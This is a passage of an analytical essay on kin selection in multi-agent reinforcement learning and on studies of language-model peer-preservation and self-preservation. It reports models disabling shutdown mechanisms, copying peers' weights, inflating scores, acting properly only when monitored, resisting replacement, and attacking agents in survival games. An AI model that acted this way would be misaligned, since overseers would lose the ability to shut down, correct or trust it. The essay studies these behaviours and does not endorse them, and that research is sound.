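4. Old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back. Lifespans became shorter, but the population grew.

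The last stage looks like self-sacrifice, and Abrantes and colleagues tested whether it helped the family. When they blocked all attacks within one family, that family became smaller. The same test before the fourth stage made the family larger, so the agents seem to have learned when killing a relative was useful.

These four stages were clearest when the reward used the amount of food relatives collected, which gives faster feedback than the original count of living relatives. With the original reward, the same stages appeared less smoothly because some families learned much faster than others.

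The program gave each network a number for its kinship with each agent it could see, so the network only had to learn to use the number, not work out who its relatives were. When the researchers hid the number, genetic diversity in the population fell more slowly over a 500-step run. Favouring kin therefore did help the largest families take over.

But this selection among genes did not shape the networks. Abrantes and colleagues trained five networks and assigned them to the five genes at random in each training episode. If a family died out, the program kept its network and used it again in the next episode, with everything it had learned. The agents learned to sacrifice themselves because the reward favoured it, through the same kind of training that teaches an agent to avoid a cliff.

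This worked better than the evolutionary algorithm that Abrantes and colleagues used for comparison, which selected networks by the size of their families. When they put the best families from both methods in one world, those trained by reward consistently drove the others to extinction. The comparison somewhat favours training by reward, since the evolutionary algorithm was not designed for worlds where competitors also keep changing.

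In a second experiment, agents could be partly related. Each agent had 32 genes and inherited half from each of two parents. Training improved the survival of the founders' genes, and the agents seemed to gather in one area to find mates. However, one network controlled every agent, so even "unrelated" agents had identical weights, and kinship existed only in the labels and the reward.

### Weighting rewards by similarity

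Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, argue that this second experiment does not yet clearly show social behaviour beyond simple teams. They propose similar rewards for living relatives in future simulations. In the experiments they have run so far, nobody is born or dies, and an agent's reward depends on what others earn:

inclusive reward of i = own payoff + h × partner's payoff

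Here h is the fraction of gene positions at which the two agents match. With a benefit b of 3 and a cost c of 1, cooperating changes an agent's inclusive reward by 3h − 1, whatever its partner does. This increases the reward when h is greater than 1/3, and in general when h is greater than c/b.

The first experiment used 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two possible versions each. Every agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with every other, and used Q-learning to choose a separate action for each opponent. Its input identified the opponent but did not include the opponent's genes. After training, agents cooperated with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was greater than c/b and defected against the rest. Without the inclusive reward, they all defected. Rosseau and colleagues conclude that the results match Hamilton's rule.

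The threshold was bound to appear, though, because it follows directly from the reward. The experiment shows that Q-learning can find the better of two actions against each opponent, even when the agent can't see the genes that determine which is better. The robots that Waibel and colleagues evolved were a real test of Hamilton's rule, because nothing rewarded them for sharing.

In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so each had to use one strategy for everyone. Rosseau and colleagues tested whether limited dispersal would make cooperation more common. They divided 64 agents into eight communities of eight. Members of a community had the same three genes, and each community had a different combination. Each agent had nine neighbours on average. The researchers varied the dispersal coefficient, which is the chance of a link between agents in different communities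 divided by the chance of a link within one.

Cooperation became more common when more links stayed within communities and when the benefit was larger relative to the cost. This again follows from the reward, since an agent with one strategy should cooperate if its neighbours' average similarity exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b. If links within a community are ten times as likely as links between communities, the average similarity is about 0.75, so agents should cooperate once the benefit is about 1.3 times the cost. Some agents cooperated even without the inclusive reward, when defecting always gave them a higher reward, so imperfect learning may account for part of the cooperation.

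The experiment also leaves out competition between neighbouring relatives, because an agent that receives help in these networks doesn't displace anyone. In animals, that competition can cancel the advantage of limited dispersal.

### Similarity and relatedness

The claim that these results match Hamilton's rule has a more basic problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that altruism can evolve only if those who receive help are more likely than average to be altruists themselves, and h is not defined relative to that average.

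Two random agents with binary genes match at half of their positions on average, so the standard formula for relatedness gives

r = (h − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2h − 1

The table applies both measures to the 64 agents, again with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

| Matching genes out of six | Number of other agents | Similarity (h) | Relatedness (r) | 3h − 1 | 3r − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1 |
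| 4 | 15 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 15 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 6 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −0.5 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

Under the inclusive reward, each agent gains by cooperating with 41 of the 63 others, including the 20 that are no more similar to it than a random member of the population. Hamilton's rule would favor helping only the six that differ from it in a single gene. The inclusive reward therefore favors helping unrelated agents, which natural selection would not.

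The same error affects the second experiment. If links between communities are as likely as links within them, an agent's neighbours are a random sample of the population, and selection should not favour helping them. But their average similarity to the agent is about 0.49, so the inclusive reward favours cooperation once the benefit is slightly more than twice the cost.

The inclusive reward also leaves out negative relatedness, under which kin selection can favour harming an opponent. Because h is never negative, an agent is at worst indifferent to an opponent's payoff.

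r is an average over the genome, but Hamilton's rule concerns the particular gene that causes the helping. *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages* points out that shared ancestry makes relatives about equally related across the whole genome, which allows traits that depend on many genes to evolve. The 64 agents have no ancestors, and none of their six genes makes them help. If one did, two agents that differed only at that gene would be unrelated for the purpose of helping, even though they matched at the other five.

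Competition can correct the missing comparison. Suppose a world is full, so that each additional agent displaces a random one. A helper gives up c offspring identical to itself, and the recipient raises b more offspring that are like the recipient. The population then has b − c agents too many, and the agents they displace have an average similarity of h̄ to the helper. The total similarity between the helper and the population changes by

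hb − c − h̄(b − c)

This is positive exactly when

b × (h − h̄) / (1 − h̄) > c

which is Hamilton's rule with the proper measure of relatedness. A reward that simply adds up similarity can therefore produce the right behaviour if agents compete for a limited number of places. Abrantes and colleagues' world roughly meets this condition, because food limits the population. It may also explain why agents there attacked other families from the start. Killing a stranger does not directly change the killer's reward, but it leaves more food for relatives. Rosseau and colleagues expect something similar in their planned simulations, where scarcity should lead agents to favour close relatives over distant ones.

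### What the designer supplies

Both sets of experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce nepotism, and even self-sacrifice for relatives, without selecting among networks. Given only a general reward for surviving genes, Abrantes and colleagues' agents learned to let their young eat them. A process can therefore fail the second of the three tests, because no network's copying or removal depends on how it treats its kin, and still pass the third.

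The experiments cannot show that kinship produces concern for relatives, because the designers put that concern into the reward. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that their reward comes from outside the agent and write that "it's given by God, and therefore, only possible within a simulation".

Genes matter in these experiments only because the designers chose to base the weights on them. The learning algorithms would work just as well with any other weights. If a designer replaced h with 1 − h, the same agents would learn to favour those least like them.

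Rewarding a team for its joint result is a simple case of the same design, where each teammate's reward has a weight of 1. A developer could train copies of a language model this way just to get more work done, and the copies would probably learn to help one another. But agents with entirely different parameters could learn to do so from the same reward, so cooperation between the copies would not be evidence that they treat each other as kin.

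## Do current language models protect their relatives or themselves?

In experiments, some language models have disobeyed instructions so that another model would not be shut down, although nobody asked them to protect it or rewarded them for doing so. Researchers call this peer-preservation. It resembles the loyalty that kin selection produces in animals, just as a model's resistance to its own shutdown resembles a survival instinct. But either behaviour may instead come from human writing or from ordinary training. To tell these sources apart, we need to know whom models protect and what makes them more or less likely to do so.

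### Peer-preservation

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model had a task that, if done faithfully, would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent, its peer. The model could also read a record of their past work together, which described the peer as cooperative and trusted (a good peer), mixed (neutral) or uncooperative (bad). The record contained no instruction to protect the peer.

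All eight models protected peers at least sometimes. They gave peers better marks than they deserved, disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied weights to safety, or behaved properly only when they expected monitoring. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 percent. These are the highest rates, for particular models and tasks. The models also protected bad peers, though less than good ones.

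Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly. It called the shutdown unethical, argued that its peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to change the user's mind.

According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Potter said the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and not a motive. Critics objected that the models may have recognised the situation as a simulation and behaved as they thought the story required. The researchers repeated some scenarios with software that companies use to run AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. This makes unusual software a less likely cause of the behaviour, but the company and the threatened peer were still fictional.

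### Four explanations

The researchers don't know why the models acted this way. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) lists some of their suggestions, including patterns learned from human data, a general aversion to harming other agents, and something like solidarity among AIs. A model might also keep itself or another model it works with running to finish a task. Training might have selected for loyalty to kin or for survival, as evolution did.

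| Explanation | Whom should a model protect? | What should change its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing | Whoever a person in its place would protect | The kind of story it seems to be in |
| Overextended training against harm | Anyone who seems about to suffer harm, human or AI | More or less of this training |
| Survival as a means to a task | Itself, and others the task depends on | How much the task matters and whether shutdown would interrupt it |
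| Selection for kin or survival | Itself, and close relatives more than distant ones | How closely related the other model is |

### Human employees as peers

An independent 2026 replication tested five of the same models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In most scenarios, they again protected good peers more than bad ones. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran their own experiment on Gemini 3 Flash. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, so the 99.7 percent figure may not describe the current version.

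The replicators then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the history of working together the same. The four models tested did not protect the employee significantly more or less than the AI. Their reports almost always made clear whether they were assessing a person or an AI, so they had noticed the change.

This counts against loyalty to kin. Models share training text, methods and sometimes weights, so a disposition shaped by kinship should favour an AI over an office worker. The effect of past cooperation doesn't suggest kinship either, since whether two parties are related doesn't depend on how well they have cooperated. It looks more like reciprocity or an ordinary human sense of who deserves help.

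How much weight the comparison can bear depends on the number of runs, which the replicators state inconsistently. Their main text gives 50 for each combination of model, scenario and peer, but a table in the appendix gives 100. With 50 runs in each of two conditions and rates near one-half, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points. With 100 runs it is 14. A single comparison could therefore miss a moderate preference for AI peers, although a very strong one would probably have shown up. The replicators themselves say that 50 runs confirm the direction of the original effect but not its size.

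The replicators also tested five models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 2 billion to 397 billion weights. Larger models tended to protect peers less, though the decline was not steady. If peer-preservation were a clever strategy, larger models should be better at it, but they may also be better at applying their safety training or at noticing that a scenario is artificial. The smallest model looked up its history with the peer in about 46 percent of runs, so the replicators added a reminder, which raised the share to about 99 percent.

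Gemini 3 Flash protected peers more when it reasoned for longer before acting, while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protected them less. In almost all the runs where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification, so it was not simply confused about the task.

To find out when the behaviour arises, the replication study tested OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. The study tested the model after it had learned to imitate example answers, after it had learned to prefer the better of two answers, and at the end of training.

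| Stage of training | Four kinds of misconduct added together | Copying weights | Feigning compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 16.3% | 9.1% | 0.7% |
| After learning preferences | 17.5% | | |
| Final model | 15.1% | 2.8% | 5.0% |

Later training changed the form of the misconduct more than its amount. If training against harm had caused the misconduct, we might expect the total to rise through these stages, but the first stage could already have taught it. The original model had only learned to predict text and can't use the tools the test requires, so the experiment can't show whether that model already had the tendency. The experiment also covers only one small model.

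### Self-preservation

Some models also resist their own shutdown more often when a peer is present or mentioned. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang (2026) gave four models decisions about their own shutdown, with and without mention of a peer. Mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1 to 43 percent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. Yang describes three patterns among the four models: overriding the shutdown strategically, refusing on ethical grounds, and complying fully. Potter and colleagues found a similar effect. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31 percent of the time with a peer present and 1 percent without one.

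A general drive to survive should appear even without a peer. Kin selection can make survival more valuable when relatives depend on it, as with Hamilton's warning-coloured moths, but it is unclear what the peers stood to gain here. Human stories offer a simpler explanation, since their characters often stay alive for someone else's sake. Gemini 3 Flash gave a similar reason when it wrote that its peer would "lose its partner".

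Evidence is mixed on whether models resist shutdown when no peer model is involved. Thorstad concludes from experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but that most of the results for twelve other models might be evidence against such resistance being widespread.

Models sometimes seem to protect themselves in order to complete a task. Kahn reports a March 2026 finding by Google DeepMind that scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappeared when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the model's goal. But Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that the prompts in that research contained no such language. Protecting a peer also meant doing the assigned task badly, so the models can hardly have done it to complete that task.

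Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a subtler bias by asking 23 models whether to replace an AI system already in use with one that scored slightly better on average. Every model faced each of 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model favoured the old system in the first role and the new system in the second.

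This rate was above 40 percent for 13 of the 23 models. It was 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that chose at random would score 25 percent, but it would also vote against its own side in both roles 25 percent of the time. The models almost never did that, so inconsistency alone does not explain the bias.

It is less clear that the models were trying to preserve themselves. They also argued for the new system when given that role, although a system that nobody has installed yet has no position to lose. They warned of switching costs when they were the old system and dismissed the same costs when they were the new one, so they may have been arguing for whichever role they were given. The bias was strongest when the two systems' average scores were less than two percentage points apart, which left the most room for argument.

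More reasoning reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed it in 69.8 percent of scenarios with little reasoning and 37.9 percent with a lot. We would not expect this if the models were carefully working out how to survive.

The bias also weakened when the prompt described the new system as a continuation of the old one, and strengthened when it described the two as competitors. An animal that gives way to its offspring would fit the same pattern, but people also step aside more readily for an heir than for a rival, and the relationship here existed only in the prompt.

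### Language models in a survival game

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), language models controlled agents in a world inspired by Sugarscape, a simulation of agents that gather food. The agents used energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could gather more energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

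In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. When the researchers told the agent it was a player in a simulation game, attacks fell to 16.7 percent for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 50 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

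Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's response to this sentence may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because the model attacked more when it did not think it was playing. But if one sentence about a game can nearly stop the attacks, they may depend mostly on what kind of story the model takes itself to be in. The sample also seems small. The reported percentages and averages fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

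In another test, agents had to cross a deadly poison zone to fetch treasure. GPT-4o obeyed in 33 percent of trials, compared with 100 percent when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead. The agents that turned back may not have valued survival for its own sake, because an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure.

Each agent's prompt listed its parent and descendants, so the simulation could have tested for loyalty to kin, but Masumori and Ikegami did not analyse whether agents shared more with their own families. The two-agent trials suggest that having the same weights does not protect agents from each other. GPT-4o's victims were presumably other copies of GPT-4o, although nothing in the prompt indicated this.

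### Judges and their students

A better test of loyalty to kin is to vary how closely two models are related. Developers often use language models as judges to score other models' answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such judges favour models trained on their answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. The three original models then compared the trained copies' answers to new questions, two at a time.

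For each student, the researchers compared its own teacher's verdicts with those of a second judge:

bias = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate from both judges) ÷ average win rate from both judges

They then averaged this over the two judges' students. Suppose each student wins 60 percent of the time when its teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does. Its average is 50 percent, and its win rate with its own teacher is 10 points higher, so the bias is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent.

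The bias was close to zero when the two judges were GPT-4o and Llama, but large when they were GPT-4o and Gemini. Li and colleagues then varied how the GPT and Gemini judges were related to the models that wrote the students' training answers.

| The training answers came from | Average bias |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering the prompts it had trained on | 19.3% |
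| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

The bias is smaller for more distant relatives, as kin selection would predict. In the second and third rows, the models being judged were in effect the judge's grandchildren, and they did almost as well as its children.

But the judges did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to pick out their own students' answers. The bias seems to come from style, since students write like their teachers and judges apparently favour answers that resemble their own. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their stylistic habits cut the bias between GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8 percent.

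Animals can also identify relatives by resemblance, but kin selection did not produce the judges' preference, and favouring a student did not reduce a judge's own chances of being copied.

This kind of bias could still start to act like kin selection if developers used the judges' scores to decide which models to keep. A judge's preferences would then make its students more likely to be kept, and those preferences could spread if the students inherited them and became judges themselves. The first step may already be happening on a small scale. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than a ranking based on human votes did. Li and colleagues count these models as GPT-4's students.

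### Names, families and colours

Models acting as judges might also favour their relatives when they know whose work they are judging. In a 2026 experiment, three openly available models reviewed computer code, and the researcher varied only the name of the model that had supposedly written it. OpenAI's gpt-oss trusted code most when it carried an OpenAI name. With instructions in English, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 trusted Anthropic names most and its own family least, but its distrust of its own family disappeared when the instructions were in Polish. None of the three consistently favoured models from its own country. These results look more like opinions about particular companies than loyalty to kin. The experiment used only 63 pairs of code samples, and the models answered without reasoning first.

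Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compared model families with meaningless groups. They gave 12 models questions that each had one right answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When groups weren't mentioned, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time. The researchers then assigned the model and the other participants to groups.

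| How the groups differed | Followed its own group's wrong answer | Followed the other group's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no explanation | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

A real family tie had about the same effect as an arbitrary colour. Without one unusual model that affects the averages, conformity to a model's own group still increased by similar amounts, 4.4 percentage points for family and 3.8 for colour. If models had evolved to recognise kin, we would expect family to matter much more than colour. People, however, also favour their own group when the groups are arbitrary, as psychologists have described for decades. When the models reasoned step by step, most of the group effect disappeared, and only colour still had a small but statistically significant effect.

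*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) also used arbitrary groups. It found that agents gave more to members of their own group. This bias vanished when they learned that the other group was entirely human, but it could persist if they were unsure. That suggests the agents have learned a rule about how to treat people, in addition to a more general habit of favoring their own group.

Shared identity can also form outside such tests. Soffer and colleagues mention an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents collaborated, called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective", and pressed one another to follow group norms, to the point of dying for the collective. This resembles the self-sacrifice of cells in a body, but there are other possible explanations. Agents that have learned to work towards a joint result might put that result above any one agent's survival,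 or they may have been imitating self-sacrificing swarms from science fiction.

### Cooperating with similar models

A model could also help its relatives because it expects them to think as it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models went from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating once similarity reached somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

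Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o cooperated some of the time at every similarity level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity but never at 100 percent. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so small differences between models mean little.

In their written reasoning, many models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. If the other player copies the model's choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperation changes the model's expected reward by

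s × b − c

Cooperating therefore yields a net gain when s × b > c, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness. Kundu and colleagues calculate that a similarity above one-half is enough to support cooperation in the experiment's game.

The rules look the same because both depend on how strongly one player's behaviour predicts the other's, but the motives are very different. An animal that satisfies Hamilton's rule may lose by helping, while the gene behind its behaviour gains. A model that reasons this way cooperates because it expects to benefit, not because it cares about the other player. When another model was used to classify the players' reasoning, their own advantage was an important consideration throughout, while the total benefit to both players rarely came up.

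Shared ancestry may not be necessary either. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether models expected to reason alike, not on whether they were the same model.

Models also relied on irrelevant evidence. Some cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on dice rolls and coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. People are similarly more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

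### Weighing the explanations

Selection for kin or survival explains the least. It predicts that relatedness should matter, but people received about as much protection as AI peers, and models split by colour about as strongly as by family. The only clear gradient of relatedness appeared among the judges, and writing style is a simpler explanation for it. No known process would have selected for this behaviour either. No developer is known to have copied models because they saved their peers, and one that noticed them doing so would more likely try to remove the behaviour.

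The idea that models try to survive so they can complete a task explains why self-preservation can depend on how strongly a prompt stresses the goal. It could also explain why agents working on a joint project help one another. It is a much weaker explanation of why some models spoil their assigned task to protect a peer, unless they had another goal that the peer's survival served.

The idea that models apply their training against harm too broadly fits Claude Haiku's refusals especially well. Anthropic tells Claude not to help people harm others, and also tells it that the company intends to preserve the weights of retired models, so Claude might well conclude that shutting a model down is wrong. This idea would also explain why models treat people and AI peers equally and why they protect bad peers. It doesn't explain why they protect good peers more, or why GPT-4o killed another agent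 in the survival game.

Imitation of human writing accounts for more of the evidence than any other explanation. People protect their colleagues, do more for those who have treated them well, take sides over trivial differences and behave differently in games. Kin selection may have contributed indirectly, by shaping the people whose writing the models learned from. But human writing also contains betrayal, indifference and acceptance of death, so imitation alone could explain almost any result.

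Imitation also does not explain why models that learned from much the same kind of text behave so differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preservation rate was 3.5 percent, while GPT-5.2's was 61.3 percent. Human writing probably gives models many possible responses to a threatened shutdown, and later training and the prompt make some of them much more likely than others.

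## Would these pressures produce care for humans?

Human writing contains so much devotion because humans evolved to look after helpless young. Recreating kinship and death in AI training might produce similar devotion, but not necessarily to people, because evolved care began with relatives and people are not an AI's relatives. Whether an AI's devotion would extend to people depends on how human care for children turned into care for strangers.

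### How parental care evolved

Natural selection favors parental care most when the young are few, take a lot of time and energy to produce, and can't survive alone. A fish that scatters thousands of eggs loses little when one dies, whereas a mammal that has carried a single infant for months loses a large part of its lifetime's reproduction. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* explains that mammals are also born fairly undeveloped and need milk. Human children take unusually long to grow up.

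Selection for care changed the mammalian brain. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone found only in mammals, and of its receptors change during pregnancy. Fathers often enter their caring phase only at or after the birth. In experiments, nasal oxytocin strengthened adults' preference for infant faces and made women more responsive to crying.

The psychologist Stephanie Preston traces human altruism to this system. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* summarises the evidence behind her account, drawn from rats, mice and monkeys that retrieve helpless young. Adults without young tend to avoid newborns at first, but approach them after giving birth or just spending time near them. The medial preoptic area, a small region of the hypothalamus, is critical to retrieval. The wider circuit overlaps with the brain's general system for motivation and reward. It can lead an animal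 to protect unrelated young, and Preston thinks it helps explain why people run into burning buildings to save strangers.

Her account covers only part of human generosity. Her definition of altruistic responding, quoted in *Compassion*, includes help prompted by another's distress or need but excludes help that depends on strategy or social norms. Parental care alone also can't explain why people cooperate more widely than other mammals, since all mammals nurse their young but cooperation between unrelated individuals is uncommon outside our species. Cassar, Cristia and colleagues suggest in *It Makes a Village* that the cause was the need for help raising children. Among 820 adults in the Solomon Islands, those who received childcare from non-relatives tended to be more generous to strangers. But generous people may find helpers more easily, so the survey doesn't settle whether the help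 or the generosity came first.

The philosopher Patricia Churchland (2011) argues in *Braintrust* that care for others grew out of self-preservation. Brain circuits that made an animal seek food and warmth for itself changed in mammals, so that it also came to care about its offspring, mates and kin. BMJ's *Morality as a Biological Phenomenon?* (2011) objects that this cannot explain why altruism is good, or when to set sympathy aside. It gives the example of an airline passenger who cannot be aggressive enough to disarm a hijacker. The objection does not challenge Churchland's account of where care came from. It matters more to anyone who hopes to copy the biology into a machine, because an accurate copy would also be unable to act aggressively when it needed to.

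### Why care reaches beyond the family

Human parents cannot detect genes, so they respond to cues that usually accompany a child of their own. *The Parental Care Motivational System and Why It Matters (for Everyone)* describes these cues as superficial, and notes that young children and other childlike things can trigger protective responses in people who have no children. An adopted baby has the same round face and cry as any other baby, and a puppy is similar enough to trigger the same response. Familiarity may be another cue. *Psychopathy to Altruism* raises the possibility that people favour relatives because they have spent a lot of time near them, which would also explain devotion to close friends.

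Seeing distress moves adults to help too, though some more than others. People who give a kidney to a stranger are more sensitive than average to fearful faces, and psychopaths are less sensitive, according to *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy*. The resulting urge to help can be indiscriminate. In experiments that *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* reviews, people favoured someone they felt empathy for over others in greater need. They also kept cooperating with that person in a Prisoner's Dilemma after the person had defected.

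Cues explain why care can reach a stranger or an animal, but not why people keep caring or argue that others should too. Reciprocity and culture explain some of this. *Value of species and the evolution of conservation ethics* (Hare, Blossey and Reeve, 2018) models people who protect other species. In the model, selection can favour this protection when enough of the benefit returns to the helper or the helper's relatives, under a rule with the same structure as Hamilton's. Moral beliefs about nature could then have evolved because they support a beneficial kind of cooperation.

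### Kin selection would favour copies

If developers, or AI systems copying themselves, recreated the conditions for kin selection, the resulting AI would help systems that carry the same heritable trait, which in practice means its copies and close descendants. People carry none of its weights, so their relatedness to it (r) is 0. As Hendrycks's argument also implied, under kin selection no benefit to people, even a cure for every disease, could outweigh a loss to the AI's own reproduction.

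Relatedness may even be negative when people and AI systems compete for the same resources, such as electricity. If two random competitors share the trait with probability 0.2, a person who lacks it has a relatedness of (0 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = −0.25. Selection would then favour harming that person whenever the harm to them was more than four times the harm to the AI. The simulated agents trained with a reward for surviving genes attacked other families in much this way.

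People could still matter to such an AI because of what they do for it. As long as they run the power stations and decide which models to copy, an AI that treats them well may leave more copies, as friendly dogs leave more puppies. But this pressure lasts only while people remain useful or in charge, and it favors whatever pleases the people who choose. Anyone who hopes for care from an AI far more capable than us wants that care to last when people are no longer useful or in charge.

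### Could crude cues include people?

An AI that evolved to protect its copies might also protect people by mistake, if evolved care depends on crude cues. Humans, for example, love puppies even though kin selection favors care for relatives.

Whether the mistake lasts depends on how much the AI loses by it. Suppose helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 3, and that copies have a relatedness of 1 and people 0. If a fraction f of those in need are people, an AI that helps everyone gains 3(1 − f) − 1 per encounter in Hamilton's terms. One that helps only copies gains 2(1 − f), which is f more.

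| Share of people among those in need | Gain from helping everyone | Gain from helping only copies | Advantage of telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When people are rare, selection acts only weakly against an AI that mistakes them for copies of itself, just as it acts only weakly against noddies that fail to recognise their chicks. But when people are common, selection quickly favours an AI that can tell the difference. This is a dilemma for the designer, because an AI that seldom meets people while it evolves may never come to treat them as it treats copies, while one that often meets them is under pressure to distinguish the two.

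Telling them apart should also be much easier for an AI than for a gull, because a program can check whether two files of weights are identical. For care to extend to people, the designers would have to withhold this information from the AI, have people show the same signals of need as copies, and ensure that misdirected help barely reduced the AI's chance of being selected. They would then have to end the selection before the AI began to live mainly among people.

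Learning could undo the spillover even without selection. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses the example of a spider in *Social drives 1* (2025). If only the sight of a big spider were innately unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes thinks they don't because the brain's reward system itself generalises, so just believing a spider is near sends a real signal of displeasure. Sympathy for a friend far away persists for the same reason. An AI whose reward came only from the welfare of actual copies of itself might at first be kind to people who resembled them, but it would unlearn this as the kindness kept failing to bring reward.

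Even if care did spill over to humans, the result might not be what we want. One commenter on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* proposes house cats as the best existing example of a weaker creature aligning a far more intelligent one, largely by co-opting maternal instinct. Many cats live very comfortably, but their owners decide whether they may go outside and whether they may breed.

### Does mortality contribute anything?

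Danger selects for care only where one individual can protect another, as when a parent's sacrifice saves a child from dying. If agents die and none can rescue another, selection favours avoiding danger and, where places are limited, taking places from others. This produces fear and competition but no care. Once rescue is possible, a relative's danger raises the benefit b, and in the parenting simulation, making life harder for infants did increase feeding.

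The helper's mortality works against care because it raises the cost c. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that birds that help raise others' young are less likely to survive. Relatives can share this cost. *Survival cost sharing among altruistic full siblings in Mendelian population* models a famine in which a sibling that alone feeds a starving sibling loses c in survival, while n siblings who share the task lose c/n each.

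Fear doesn't always reduce care, however. Stress can lead people to help when a need is immediate, and people who are sensitive to others' fear seem to be unusually generous. If Churchland is right that care grew out of self-preservation, an agent with nothing to preserve may lack what care develops from. But even if mammals came to care this way, other agents might not have to. In the Cleanup game, agents evolved a reward for other players' success even though nothing in the game could kill them.

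An AI that can be restored from a saved copy changes both sides of the calculation. Let s be the fraction of a loss that restoring doesn't undo, such as memories formed since the last save. If helper and recipient can both be restored, helping spreads when

r × s × b > s × c

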